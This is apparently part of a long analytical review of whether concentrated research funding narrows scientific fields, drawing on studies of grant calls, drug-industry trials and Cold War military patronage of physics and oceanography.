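When a large funder enters or leaves a field, investigators can compare the field before and after. The comparison is most useful if the timing is unrelated to the science, as when a donor loses a fortune. If the funder left because the work had stopped producing results, researchers might have abandoned it for the same reason. Funders have also entered and left AI alignment, for a mixture of such reasons.

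A dominant funder may affect everyone in a field at once, leaving no comparison group within it. *All power to the reviewers* (Wieczorek, Münch and Schubert, 2022) compares papers that British sociology departments submitted in 2008 and 2014 to national research assessments, which help determine how much public money universities receive. Topic diversity was generally low, and work on social problems and inequality had become less common while work on subjects such as climate change had grown. Because departments across the country faced the same assessments, comparing two dates can't separate the effect of being assessed from other changes over those six years. A comparison with sociology in a country without such assessments would help.

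Another method compares researchers who have already received a grant with others who will receive one later. Gao and colleagues did this with the National Science Foundation's education grants. Everyone in the comparison was good enough to win eventually, which removes one difference between winners and losers. However, a researcher may change topic well before her award in order to win it, and the design would then miss some of the funder's influence.

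A funder may have caused a field to narrow even if the field stays narrow after the funder leaves. If the funder narrowed the field by deciding who could stay in it, its departure won't bring back the people who left.

### What happens after a topic call

Calls for proposals on new topics provide the most direct evidence on whether funders steer research. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018, which attracted 1,234 applications, 152 of them successful. For each call, they identified scientists in Sweden who worked in the same fields but hadn't applied. They scored how closely each person's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar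 careers and whose papers had resembled the call to a similar degree in each of the five years before it.

Applicants moved towards the topic of the call by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants, which is a small shift. Losing applicants moved about as far as winners, so anyone who compared only the two groups of applicants would have concluded that the calls had no influence.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they pursue even if the proposal is rejected. But some people probably applied because they already planned to work on the topic, and matching on past papers can't rule that out. They acknowledge in the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, that they have not definitively separated the effect of the calls from the effect of who chose to apply.

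*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. The NIH regularly sets money aside for research on topics it names. Myers looked at which scientists applied for this money and how close their earlier work was to the topic. If larger awards attract scientists whose earlier work was less similar to the topic, the applications can be used to estimate how much money a move takes. The estimate also has to allow for competition, since a scientist will be less interested in a large award if she expects many rivals.

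Even a small change of direction required substantial expected funding (the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it). An abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.33 million.

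Most scientists who applied to these calls already worked on something close to the topic. According to Mancuso and Broström's summary, winners' first papers after the award closely matched the call, but the match weakened within a few years. Discussing his results in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect papers, and someone learning a new subject will be slow to produce them.

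British data show a similar return to old topics. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared grants that addressed a research council's priorities with grants for projects that researchers had proposed freely. The version in Madsen's dissertation covers 10,475 grants in physics, engineering and bioscience, 900 of them for priority topics. Madsen and Nielsen sorted each grantee's papers into 868 topics and used cosine similarity to compare the mix before, during and after the grant:

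similarity = Σ*P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ / √(Σ*P*ᵢ² × Σ*Q*ᵢ²)

where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are topic *i*'s shares of a researcher's papers in two periods. The result is 1 if the mix is the same and 0 if the periods have no topic in common.

| Average similarity | Priority grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before and after | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Madsen and Nielsen matched researchers by discipline, experience, citations and similar traits, the gap between the two types of grant was 0.084 during the grant and 0.021 afterwards. Priority grants had no noticeable effect on how many topics a researcher covered or how far apart those topics were.

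The return to old topics may be less complete than it looks. The "during" group contains only papers that researchers reported as results of the grant, and the "after" group excludes such papers. A researcher who kept publishing on the new topic and credited the grant would therefore seem to have gone back to her old one. The study also includes no unfunded researchers, so it can't show how much people change topic without a grant.

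These studies suggest that a topic call attracts people who already work close to the topic and moves them a little closer, often temporarily. If so, a funder is more likely to narrow a field by choosing whom to support than by changing established researchers' minds. But scientists in Britain, Sweden and the United States can usually apply to several funders. Someone who depends on a single foundation may be unable to fund a return to her old topic. Myers's estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics may also be too high for students, who have less to give up, and for fields that don't need laboratories.

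### Fifteen funders with similar priorities

If concentrated funding narrows research, having many funders should broaden it. Madsen's dissertation includes a study of grants from fifteen public and private Danish funders and seven British research councils. Madsen puts the total at about 65,000 grants, but the samples he lists (18,404 Danish and 41,416 British) add up to 59,820.

In Denmark, a quarter of the grantees received 82% of the funding, and a quarter of the narrowest topics received 79%. Danish public and private funders tended to favour the same subjects. When Madsen ranked nearly 4,000 narrow topics by the money they received from each kind of funder, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.53. For about 250 broad disciplines, it was 0.77. In a related study of 134 diseases, Madsen and Kaare Aagaard found a correlation of 0.89, with diabetes and breast cancer at the top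 of both lists.

Madsen and Aagaard conclude that Denmark's decentralised system does not seem to have increased diversity and may have reduced it. They suspect that the funders all judge excellence in much the same way and rarely check what the others are funding, so individually sensible decisions together support a narrow range of research. Foundations that consult the same reviewers have the same weakness. But the study had no centralised system for comparison, so it can't show that Danish research would have been more diverse with fewer funders.

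Some of the overlap may also come from the method. Madsen couldn't link Danish papers to particular grants, so he labelled each grant with the topics of everything its holder published over the next few years. If one scientist won a public grant and a private grant in the same year, both grants got the same labels, even if they paid for different work.

In Britain, where grants and papers could be linked, more than 80% of the best-funded researchers had worked on one of the best-funded topics, compared with 22% of the least-funded. Part of that gap is automatic, because a large grant raises both its holder and the holder's topic in the funding rankings. The British councils' priority grants and their other grants also went to similar subjects, with a correlation of 0.56 for narrow topics and 0.86 for disciplines. The priorities may have influenced what researchers proposed for other grants,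 or the councils may have given priority to subjects that were already doing well. Madsen writes that the data can't establish a causal link and that influence probably runs both ways.

### Funded and unfunded papers on infectious disease

Du and colleagues compared papers instead of people. They collected research on 36 infectious diseases from 1995 to 2022 and split it by whether the Web of Science, a large publication database, listed a funder. In each group, they linked two diseases if papers mentioned both, with stronger links for pairs that appeared together more often than expected from how often each disease appeared overall.

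Modularity, which measures how clearly a network divides into groups, rose from 0.46 to 0.49 in the funded network and fell from 0.45 to 0.40 in the unfunded one. Funded researchers mostly strengthened links between diseases that scientists already studied together, such as diphtheria and tetanus, while unfunded researchers did more to connect diseases that were far apart. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to conservative funding.

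Other explanations are possible. The two groups of papers may have different authors, and a large funded trial may concentrate on one disease because its design requires it. Some of the later divergence may also reflect better records. The Web of Science began collecting funding information in August 2008 and has only patchy information for earlier papers, so the early "unfunded" group must contain many funded ones. This would make the two groups look more alike in the early years than they were.

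They also compared how strongly each pair of diseases was linked in the funded and unfunded networks and fitted a line through the results. A slope of 1 would mean that funded links rose in step with unfunded ones. The slope increased from 0.58 in the earliest period to 0.92 in the latest. By this measure, the combinations of diseases that funded researchers studied became more like those everyone else studied, even as the funded network became more divided. Because the study groups all funders together, it can't show whether having fewer of them makes research more conservative.

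### Grants that give researchers more freedom

The terms a funder sets may matter as much as the topics it chooses. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, appoints them for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and required scientists to say in advance what they would produce.

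Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists, then compared how the two groups' work changed over time. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers. They also had more flops, as we would expect of people taking larger risks, and their papers' keywords suggested they were exploring newer subjects.

This is good evidence that a large funder need not make its grantees cautious, but weaker evidence that the long, flexible terms led them to explore. The institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do something original, and weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Its appointments also bring prestige and generous budgets. And if all its scientists had moved to the same new subject, each would have counted as exploring without the field becoming any broader.

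*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) avoids the selection problem by using a survey experiment. It offered academics an imaginary grant of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The academics then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, such as pursuing riskier projects or moving further from their current work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but overall the design of the grant had little effect on the academics' answers. People may behave differently with real money, though the result fits the suspicion that some of the Howard Hughes effect came from which researchers the institute chose.

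### What data a sound test needs

- The text, date and budget of every call, with a record of who suggested its topic.
- Every proposal, including the rejected ones, with the reviewers' scores and the cutoff.
- The work of winners, losers and comparable people who never applied, for at least five years before and after the call. In fields that publish informally, this should include preprints, reports and forum posts.
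- Each researcher's income from every funder, to show who could have afforded to refuse.
- A list of everyone who entered or left the field, with what they worked on.
- One set of topic labels for all years, with questions, methods and assumptions labelled separately.
- The dates of major discoveries and emergencies, and data from a similar field that the funder did not support.

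## Evidence from research funded by the drug industry

Drug companies pay for much of the research that doctors rely on. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding. This funding can bias results, making a company's trials favour its own product more often than they should. It can also bias the choice of questions, so that the trials are accurate but leave out comparisons that doctors and patients need. Intellectual monoculture depends on the choice of questions, since a field with biased results may still cover many questions.

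### Biased answers and missing questions

The evidence of bias in results is strong. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, describes a review that pooled 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions. Yet they did no worse on most of the usual quality checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

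Some of the bias probably comes from the choice of comparator, which is what the other group of patients receives. A company can choose a comparator that makes its product look good, and that choice also determines which question the trial can answer. Suppose a company tests a new epilepsy drug against a placebo and correctly finds that the drug prevents seizures. A doctor who can already prescribe several such drugs still doesn't know whether the new one is better.

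Companies usually control these choices directly. Sismondo reports that roughly 70–75% of their spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for them, rather than to grants for independent researchers. A company that runs its own trials can shift a field's priorities by adding studies, without steering any academic. Drug trials are therefore an imperfect guide to what happens when a foundation funds other people's projects.

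Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the research on how industry sponsors influence the choice of research questions in any field, and found 36 studies published by September 2017. Nineteen of them found that companies favour research on things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Drug and device makers mostly fund research on drugs and devices. Food companies tend to study single nutrients, which they can advertise in a product, rather than whole diets.

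These 19 studies compared sponsors at one point in time. They show that companies study different questions from other funders, but not that medical research as a whole covers fewer questions than it would without company funding. If public agencies leave profitable topics to companies and fund other topics instead, the field could cover more.

Seven other studies in the review used internal company documents, which are better evidence of intent. Some companies had planned research to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits, then promoted those plans through conferences and committees. But the documents came from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, not drug companies. The last ten studies asked researchers about their experiences. Industry money was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial work, but researchers disagreed about whether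 companies should help set the agenda, and those who accepted industry funding tended to be more comfortable with it.

### Companies that test their own products

*Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) measured how often large companies test only their own treatments. It covered the 577 randomized trials registered in 2006 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry, that involved the 15 companies with the most registrations. Of these trials, 82% had only one industry sponsor, and in 67% every treatment belonged to one company.

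| Type of trial | Number | One industry sponsor | All treatments from one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against placebo | 187 | 89% | 89% |
| Different doses or forms of one treatment | 105 | 87% | 81% |
| Against another active treatment | 285 | 78% | 47% |

Most of the placebo trials involved only one company, which isn't surprising because a placebo trial needs only one product. But nearly half of the trials that compared a product with another active treatment also involved only one company. Only 18 trials had two or more companies as sponsors and compared treatments that different companies had developed. Companies that sponsored a trial together usually did so because they jointly owned the treatment.

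The figure of 18 excludes trials in which a company tested its drug against a competitor's without the competitor's involvement. In about half of the 285 trials against another active treatment, the treatments did not all belong to one company, so comparisons across companies were more common than that figure suggests. However, a company that sponsors a trial alone can choose which competing drug to test against, at what dose, and how to measure success.

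Rival companies rarely work together on trials that compare their treatments. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) examined 319 trials published in 2011 that compared treatments directly. Companies funded 182 of them, which enrolled 82% of the participants. Only 23 of the 182 had two industry sponsors, and only three were "truly antagonistic comparisons". Of the company-funded trials, 57 were designed to show that a treatment was about as good as an existing one, or at least not much worse, and 55 of these gave a favourable result. Companies may have picked questions they were likely to win, or may have left losing trials unpublished.

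This pattern can make a field look broad by one measure and narrow by another. If ten companies each test their own drug against a placebo in the same number of trials, the effective number of drugs is 10, the maximum for ten drugs. But all ten companies have asked the same question, whether their drug is better than a placebo, and nobody has compared any of the 45 possible pairs of drugs.

### Drug trials in children as networks

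Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013) measured this kind of pattern in *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*. They collected 228 drug trials for six psychiatric and neurological conditions in children, all registered between January 2006 and May 2012. For each condition, they drew a network in which each point is a drug or placebo, and a link joins any two treatments that researchers have compared directly.

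They calculated diversity as the chance that two treatment groups picked at random received different treatments, which is one minus the Simpson index. They called scores between 0.7 and 0.8 poor and scores below 0.7 very low.

Centralization shows whether one comparator dominates. In the standard formula,

centralization = Σ(*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ᵢ) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

where *n* is the number of points, *d*ᵢ is the number of links at point *i*, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the number at the best-connected point. Suppose researchers have compared each of four drugs with placebo and nothing else. Placebo has four links and each drug has one, so the score is 12/12, or 1. If they also compare drug A with B and drug C with D, each drug has two links and the score falls to 8/12, or 0.67.

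Funding exclusivity is the share of drugs studied only in industry-funded trials or only in other trials. Dunn and colleagues compared both centralization and exclusivity with null models. For centralization, they generated up to 100,000 random networks of the same size and density as the real one and calculated the percentage that were less centralized.

| Condition | Trials | Trials comparing drugs | Diversity | Centralization | Percentile against random networks | Funding exclusivity |
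|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 106 | 15% | 0.81 | 0.56 | about 100 | 73% |
| Autism | 47 | 0% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 100 | 71% |
| Seizures | 38 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.43 | about 100 | 68% |
| Depression | 16 | 19% | 0.88 | 0.36 | 87 | 78% |
| Headaches | 15 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.45 | 99 | 92% |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.38 | 60 | 83% |

Dunn and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that research on all six conditions lacked diversity and was highly centralized. By their own thresholds, only autism research had poor diversity. The networks for depression and schizophrenia were not unusually centralized, since 13% and 40% of random networks, respectively, would score about as high or higher.

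The low diversity score for autism research may not mean that researchers studied few drugs. Placebo counts as a treatment in the network, so a condition scores lower when most of its trials use placebo, even if the drugs are varied. The most studied autism drug appeared in only 17% of autism trials, whereas methylphenidate appeared in 39% of ADHD trials. Industry funding was not associated with low diversity across the six conditions, though six are too few to establish a trend. Companies were the sole funders of 88% of the depression trials, which had the highest diversity score, and only 26% of the autism trials, which had the lowest.

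Across all the conditions, 61 of 84 drugs (73%) had either only industry-funded trials or only trials without industry money. Some exclusivity is inevitable. A drug with a single trial is always exclusive, and two-thirds of these trials had some industry funding. If funding were random, a drug with two trials would therefore have a 56% chance of being exclusive:

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

With three trials the chance would be 33%. The 92% for headaches is therefore less striking than it looks, since 15 trials covered 12 drugs. The comparison with reshuffled data is more convincing. In four of the six conditions, exclusivity was higher than in at least 97% of the reshuffled versions, so industry and other funders did tend to study different drugs.

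Separation between the two kinds of sponsor can broaden a field if each studies drugs that the other would ignore. It also means that much of the evidence on a drug comes from one kind of sponsor, and the other doesn't check it. Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs and genes were more likely to replicate when different authors had supported them.

Independent researchers can't always provide such a check. ProMarket, an economics publication, points out that drug candidates are generally private property, so scientists need the owner's permission to study them. A public agency may therefore be unable to run a comparison even if it has the money.

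### Why both kinds of sponsor avoided comparisons

Only 25 of the 228 trials in children (11%) compared two drugs. The share was 8% for trials with industry funding and 17% for the rest. The size of this gap depends partly on which conditions each group studied. Non-industry funders paid for many of the autism trials, and no autism trial compared two drugs, perhaps because no drug had yet been shown to work well. Excluding autism, the figures by condition come to about 9% for industry-funded trials and 24% for the others.

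Companies therefore seem to have avoided comparisons more than other funders did, but those funders also avoided them most of the time. Even if industry-funded trials had matched the others' 17%, five out of six trials would still not have compared two drugs, so removing company money would not have been enough to fix the problem.

In the trials for seizures, 57% of the drugs under study already had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for controlling seizures. A lack of proven treatments can justify using a placebo, but it doesn't explain these trials. Dunn and colleagues suggest that drug regulators have contributed to the use of placebos, because companies can win approval without comparing a new drug with existing ones. A rule like this could make a field narrow even if it had dozens of independent funders, since each would have the same reason to choose a placebo.

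### Cancer trials since 2008

In the much larger field of cancer research, *Federal and Industry Sponsorship in US Cancer Clinical Trials* (Unger, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,569 trials led by companies with 2,112 led by federal agencies, all begun between 2008 and 2024.

| Kind of trial | Industry | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment with a single drug | 77.4% | 48.6% |
| Prevention | 1.1% | 4.7% |
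| Drugs combined with radiotherapy (share of treatment trials) | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Drugs combined with surgery (share of treatment trials) | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Reducing the amount of treatment | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Rare cancers | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Children | 5.3% | 16.1% |

This pattern fits commercial motives well. A company gains little from showing that patients could take less of its drug, or that surgery would help them more. Much of the difference is in the type of question asked, so counting the cancers or drugs studied would miss it.

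However, shares can exaggerate how much companies neglect a subject. Prevention trials made up 1.1% of companies' trials, a much smaller share than for federal agencies. But companies ran about 105 prevention trials and federal agencies about 99, because companies ran far more trials overall.

Funding has also shifted toward industry. According to UNC School of Medicine's *Yara Abdou co-published an editorial on funding gaps in cancer clinical trials*, the number of patients joining industry trials doubled between 2008 and 2022, while the number joining federally supported trials stayed flat. SWOG, a research network that took part in Unger's study, expresses concern in its announcement *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* that questions without commercial appeal may go unanswered as industry's dominance grows.

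Growth in company trials alone would do little to narrow the field. Single-drug treatment trials made up about 72% of company and federal trials combined. If companies doubled their number of trials while federal agencies kept theirs the same, that share would rise only to about 75%, and every federal trial would still take place. The field would narrow more if company trials reduced the number of federal ones by competing for the same patients and hospital staff. Unger and colleagues compared the two groups of trials but did not test whether one displaces the other.

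Federal and industry sponsors can also depend on each other. According to SWOG, federal money pays for much of the basic science and early testing, companies take drugs through to approval, and federal trials then combine the approved drugs with each other or with surgery and radiation. A field that lost either kind of sponsor could end up studying fewer questions.

### Do companies change what academics study?

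It is harder to establish whether companies also influence academic research. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, analysed 95,415 papers published from 1999 to 2018 in the 30 health and biomedical journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. They drew one map linking frequent co-authors among the 200 institutions that published most, and another of the phrases that most often appeared together in the papers.

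Five drug companies were on the institution map in each decade. Their links to other institutions rose from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second. Roche went from one link to 11, spread over four clusters of institutions. About 40% of the frequent phrases concerned molecules and cells, nearly 15% cancer and 8% heart disease. At most 1% fell into categories such as pathogens or the environment.

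Testoni and colleagues conclude that drug companies help set the agenda of medical research. But the maps show only that companies collaborate with leading institutions and that leading journals publish a lot of molecular biology. They don't show that institutions with company partners moved towards these topics, or that other institutions didn't. Companies may have sought out universities that already did the work they wanted. The study has no funding data. Six of its 30 journals specialise in cancer, which must account for some of the cancer phrases.

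The companies held modest positions in the network. Roche's betweenness, which reflects its importance as a bridge between other members, was 0.003 in the second decade, about a twentieth of the University of London's 0.062. The team also didn't calculate whether topics became less diverse over time, so the study can't show that medical research narrowed.

Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, give a reason to doubt that companies are mainly to blame for the neglect of some diseases. They compared the distribution of 8.6 million papers across 16 groups of diseases with the harm each group caused, measured in years of life lost to illness, disability and early death. Papers with industry involvement matched the distribution of harm about as well as other papers did. Only late-stage drug trials with industry involvement matched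 it noticeably worse.

The mismatch between research and disease halved from 1999 to 2019, almost entirely because the burden of infectious disease fell. The share of papers on each group of diseases barely changed, and whatever kept those shares stable affected research with and without industry involvement. The result is limited because Schmallenbach and colleagues lacked complete data on company funding and relied partly on authors' employers to identify industry involvement. Their 16 disease groups are also too broad to show whether companies favour drugs over prevention within, for example, heart disease.

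The opening of large industrial plants provides a better test of cause. Xia, an economist at Cornell University, compared places where these plants opened with the runner-up locations. Scientists near a new plant shifted towards more applied research that was relevant to companies, but the quantity and quality of their work did not fall. The shift occurred only when the plant funded research or employed highly skilled people.

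Xia also found that companies drew scientists' attention to new topics without funding or working with them. A study that compared company-funded scientists with unfunded colleagues nearby could therefore underestimate how much companies steer research. However, Xia studied industrial plants rather than drug companies specifically. A shift towards applied work could also make a field narrower or broader, depending on what its scientists did before.

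Surveys suggest a similar influence. *Scientist's industry engagement and the research agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021) found that German scientists who worked more with industry were more likely to consider commercial factors when choosing a topic. Part of this association could be a selection effect, because scientists with commercial interests may be more likely to seek out companies.

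### When industry money encourages exploration

The clearest case of industry broadening academic work comes from plant biology. The sociologist James Evans mapped more than 18,000 papers on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that geneticists use as a standard test organism. He linked papers that shared themes, methods or citations, then compared the network with the papers' funding. *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010) reports that government-funded work clustered around established ideas, while industry-funded work was more likely to stray from them by trying new combinations of genes, new techniques or unexplored biological processes.

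Evans attributes the difference to what each sponsor rewards. Other scientists decide who receives government grants, so applicants have little reason to depart from accepted theory. Companies want discoveries that might make money and care less about which theory explains them. Avin's simulation of peer review is consistent with this explanation, since reviewers who could judge only familiar projects kept funding areas with little value left.

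Despite this gain, Evans wrote that industry pushes scientists "to know less about more" and warned that relying too much on companies could weaken theory and the patient work of confirming earlier results. According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, a summary of the 2006 version of his study, he found strong support for the idea that industry makes academics more exploratory, but more modest support for the idea that government funding makes them less so.

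Companies may also have chosen scientists who were already inclined to explore, and a company looking for useful plant genes has different incentives from one seeking drug approval. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that commercial funding always narrows research.

Sponsors can narrow one dimension of a field while widening another because they care about some choices and not others. A drug company wants its trials to include its own product, so it studies new drugs but has little reason to compare them with rivals. In the *Arabidopsis* research, companies cared about useful discoveries but not theory, so the range of genes and techniques grew while less work went into theory. A public agency that relies on peer review may do the reverse, building up a theory through many similar experiments.

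IIM Bangalore's *The field factor* describes a study that compared novelty, defined as unusual combinations of existing knowledge, across scientific fields. In fields where companies published more, papers drew together a greater range of existing knowledge but were less likely to combine ideas from distant subjects. Whether these fields seem more or less adventurous therefore depends on whether one counts the ideas that papers bring together or measures the distance between them. The finding is an association, and companies may prefer to publish in fields where nearby ideas are easy to combine.

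## Evidence from research funded by the military

After the Second World War, the military funded nearly all academic physics research in the United States. Kaiser (2020) reports in the lecture *Cold War Classroom* that, by the historian Paul Forman's count, the military's share was 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as military because it was responsible for the nuclear weapons complex, though it was civilian in name. The military share rose even though the United States had set up the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, in 1950. Kaiser adds that the budget for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the war.

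The military agencies behaved differently from one another, although these figures make physics look as if it had a single funder. *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (Wang, 1995) describes how Stanford physicists asked three government agencies in 1957 to pay for a two-mile particle accelerator, at an estimated cost of $78 million. Privately, they preferred the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which tended to give universities more autonomy. Scientists complained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) micromanaged them. If those two agencies had each supplied half the money for physics, the effective number of funders would have been 2. But the AEC dominated high-energy physics by then, and neither Stanford nor ONR could go ahead without its approval. It refused to join a plan for shared funding and offered to pay for the accelerator alone. A physicist with several possible funders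 could therefore depend on only one in practice.

### Did the money redirect physics?

Forman argued in *Behind quantum electronics* (1987) that military funding changed the direction of physics research. In his account, physicists believed they were choosing their own problems but had only "the illusion of autonomy". They called their work fundamental, while their patrons valued it for its military uses. Historians who share this view say that military money shifted attention from fundamental problems to devices. Their standard example is quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser.

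Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but argued that physics flourished under them. Particle physics grew, and so did subjects with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. He called the result "a diversification of physics". According to Wang, Kevles also believed that most physicists welcomed it and were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began.

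The history of the Stanford accelerator supports Kevles on one point. The physicists' proposal justified the expense almost entirely by the machine's value to high-energy physics, and they seem to have assumed that the government would pay for accelerators for their own sake. The AEC told Congress that such spending would show American superiority over the Soviet Union. That purpose required the physics to be impressive but not necessarily useful, so researchers had a good deal of freedom. It may also have favoured safe projects. The adviser who reviewed accelerator plans for the White House backed Stanford's over a rival from Midwestern universities that he considered more daring and speculative but less advanced.

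*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), published in the history of science journal *Isis*, is a different kind of reply to Forman. It examines the papers of Marlan Scully, a physicist in quantum electronics and quantum optics. Scully worked on military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and each kind of work helped the other. His case is a useful correction because it comes from the fields that Forman's supporters cite. But a study of one man can't show how common such careers were, and Scully did unusually extensive foundational work.

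Military goals could also lead to new fields of research. Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016) describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light behaves in materials, grew out of plans in the early 1960s to shoot down missiles with lasers. It also reports that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) spent half of its research and development money in the 1950s on nonmilitary research.

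### The physics that nobody can observe

Forman and Kevles agree about who paid for physics and that it grew. They disagree about what physicists would have done otherwise, and there are at least two alternatives. Suppose physics had a budget of 100 before the war and spent 40 of it on fundamental questions, then had a budget of 2,500 afterwards and spent 250 on them. Fundamental work would have received more than six times as much as it would have if physics had stayed small. But if a civilian patron had given the same 2,500 and physicists had kept spending 40% on fundamental questions, that work would have received 1,000, four times the 250 it got.

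These numbers are invented, but the real dispute has the same structure. Kevles's case is strongest if physics would have had less money without the military, and Forman's is strongest if another patron would have provided just as much. Nobody can observe either alternative, and it isn't clear that the second was possible, since Congress might never have given a civilian agency so much money.

Kaiser comes closest to making the missing comparison in his study of how American physicists taught quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales. In the 1930s, Caltech's oral exams asked students about the role of the observer and the nature of physical explanation. By the 1950s, students were advising each other to memorise stock problems. This looks like the turn away from fundamental questions that Forman described. However, if employers were behind the change, one might expect the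 style of a department's courses to correlate with where its students got jobs, and Kaiser found no such correlation.

Class size was a much better predictor. In the mid-1950s, graduate courses that kept a philosophical style averaged about 13 students and devoted 12.8% of their material to interpretation, while courses with a practical style averaged about 39 students and devoted 2.6%. Canada and Britain had an enrolment boom similar to the American one and used similar textbooks. Textbooks in western Europe, where there was little enrolment pressure, still included long philosophical sections. In 1972, after the American boom had collapsed, Stanford's physics department started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

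Kaiser criticises Forman's analysis as "dollar determinism" because it leaves out how money might change ideas. But his own explanation still allows for military influence, because the government wanted more physicists for defence. A 1958 law provided $1 billion in education aid, restricted to fields considered relevant to defence. If that policy filled physics classrooms, military priorities may have pushed out philosophical questions without anyone choosing between research topics.

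The effect could also reach hiring. In the mid-1950s, a committee at Berkeley decided that a physicist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be particularly valuable to the department. His research was hard to turn into thesis projects, and Berkeley had many graduate students to supervise. A study of grant decisions at ONR or the AEC would miss this kind of narrowing, because the department made the choice before any funder saw a proposal.

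### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

The historian Naomi Oreskes asked a similar question about oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, ONR was the only patron of American ocean research for several decades. Melbourne Briscoe, a former ONR funder who reviewed the book for the journal *Oceanography*, says ONR was the only federal source for a few years after the war and the major one for about another decade. On either account, oceanography depended more on one agency than most fields whose funding has been studied.

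The Navy funded research on some new questions. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer of the ocean where temperature changes rapidly with depth. In their review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge explain that the Navy therefore funded research on this layer, which Oreskes says "just about everyone else had ignored". The work led to an important model of how water circulates in the deep ocean. The Navy also paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine that could carry people to great depths, to help with underwater warfare and rescue. After *Alvin* had spent three years on military missions, scientists began to use it for their own research. They later discovered hot springs on the sea floor, where communities of animals live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

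Marine biology did much worse. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, but Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* notes that sea life was not a priority for the Navy. Oreskes finds it especially striking that this neglect discouraged research on the harm the Navy's own technology did to marine animals.

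The gap became obvious after the Cold War, when oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the sea by sending loud pulses of sound through it. Marine biologists and the public feared the sound would harm whales and other marine mammals. The opposition surprised the oceanographers, who had little evidence to answer it. They had few ties to biologists because they had spent decades studying the physical ocean. Oreskes also argues that the Navy's priorities made most oceanographers late to recognise climate change.

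Secrecy also narrowed the field. The Navy classified much of the data on the sea floor, so scientists without clearance could not examine or debate it, and Oreskes argues that this held back the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing maps with the detail blurred. A count of research topics would not reveal this problem, because scientists were studying the sea floor but the field lacked outsiders who could check their work.

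Briscoe disputes much of this. He says ONR looked for the best scientists and let them choose their topics, and that few physical oceanographers felt constrained. He recalls that when he was at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the early 1970s, ONR officials made up the "military relevance" of his group's projects after funding them. He also points out that no funder can pay for everything, and that the squid proposal is the main example he could find in the book of ONR turning down research.

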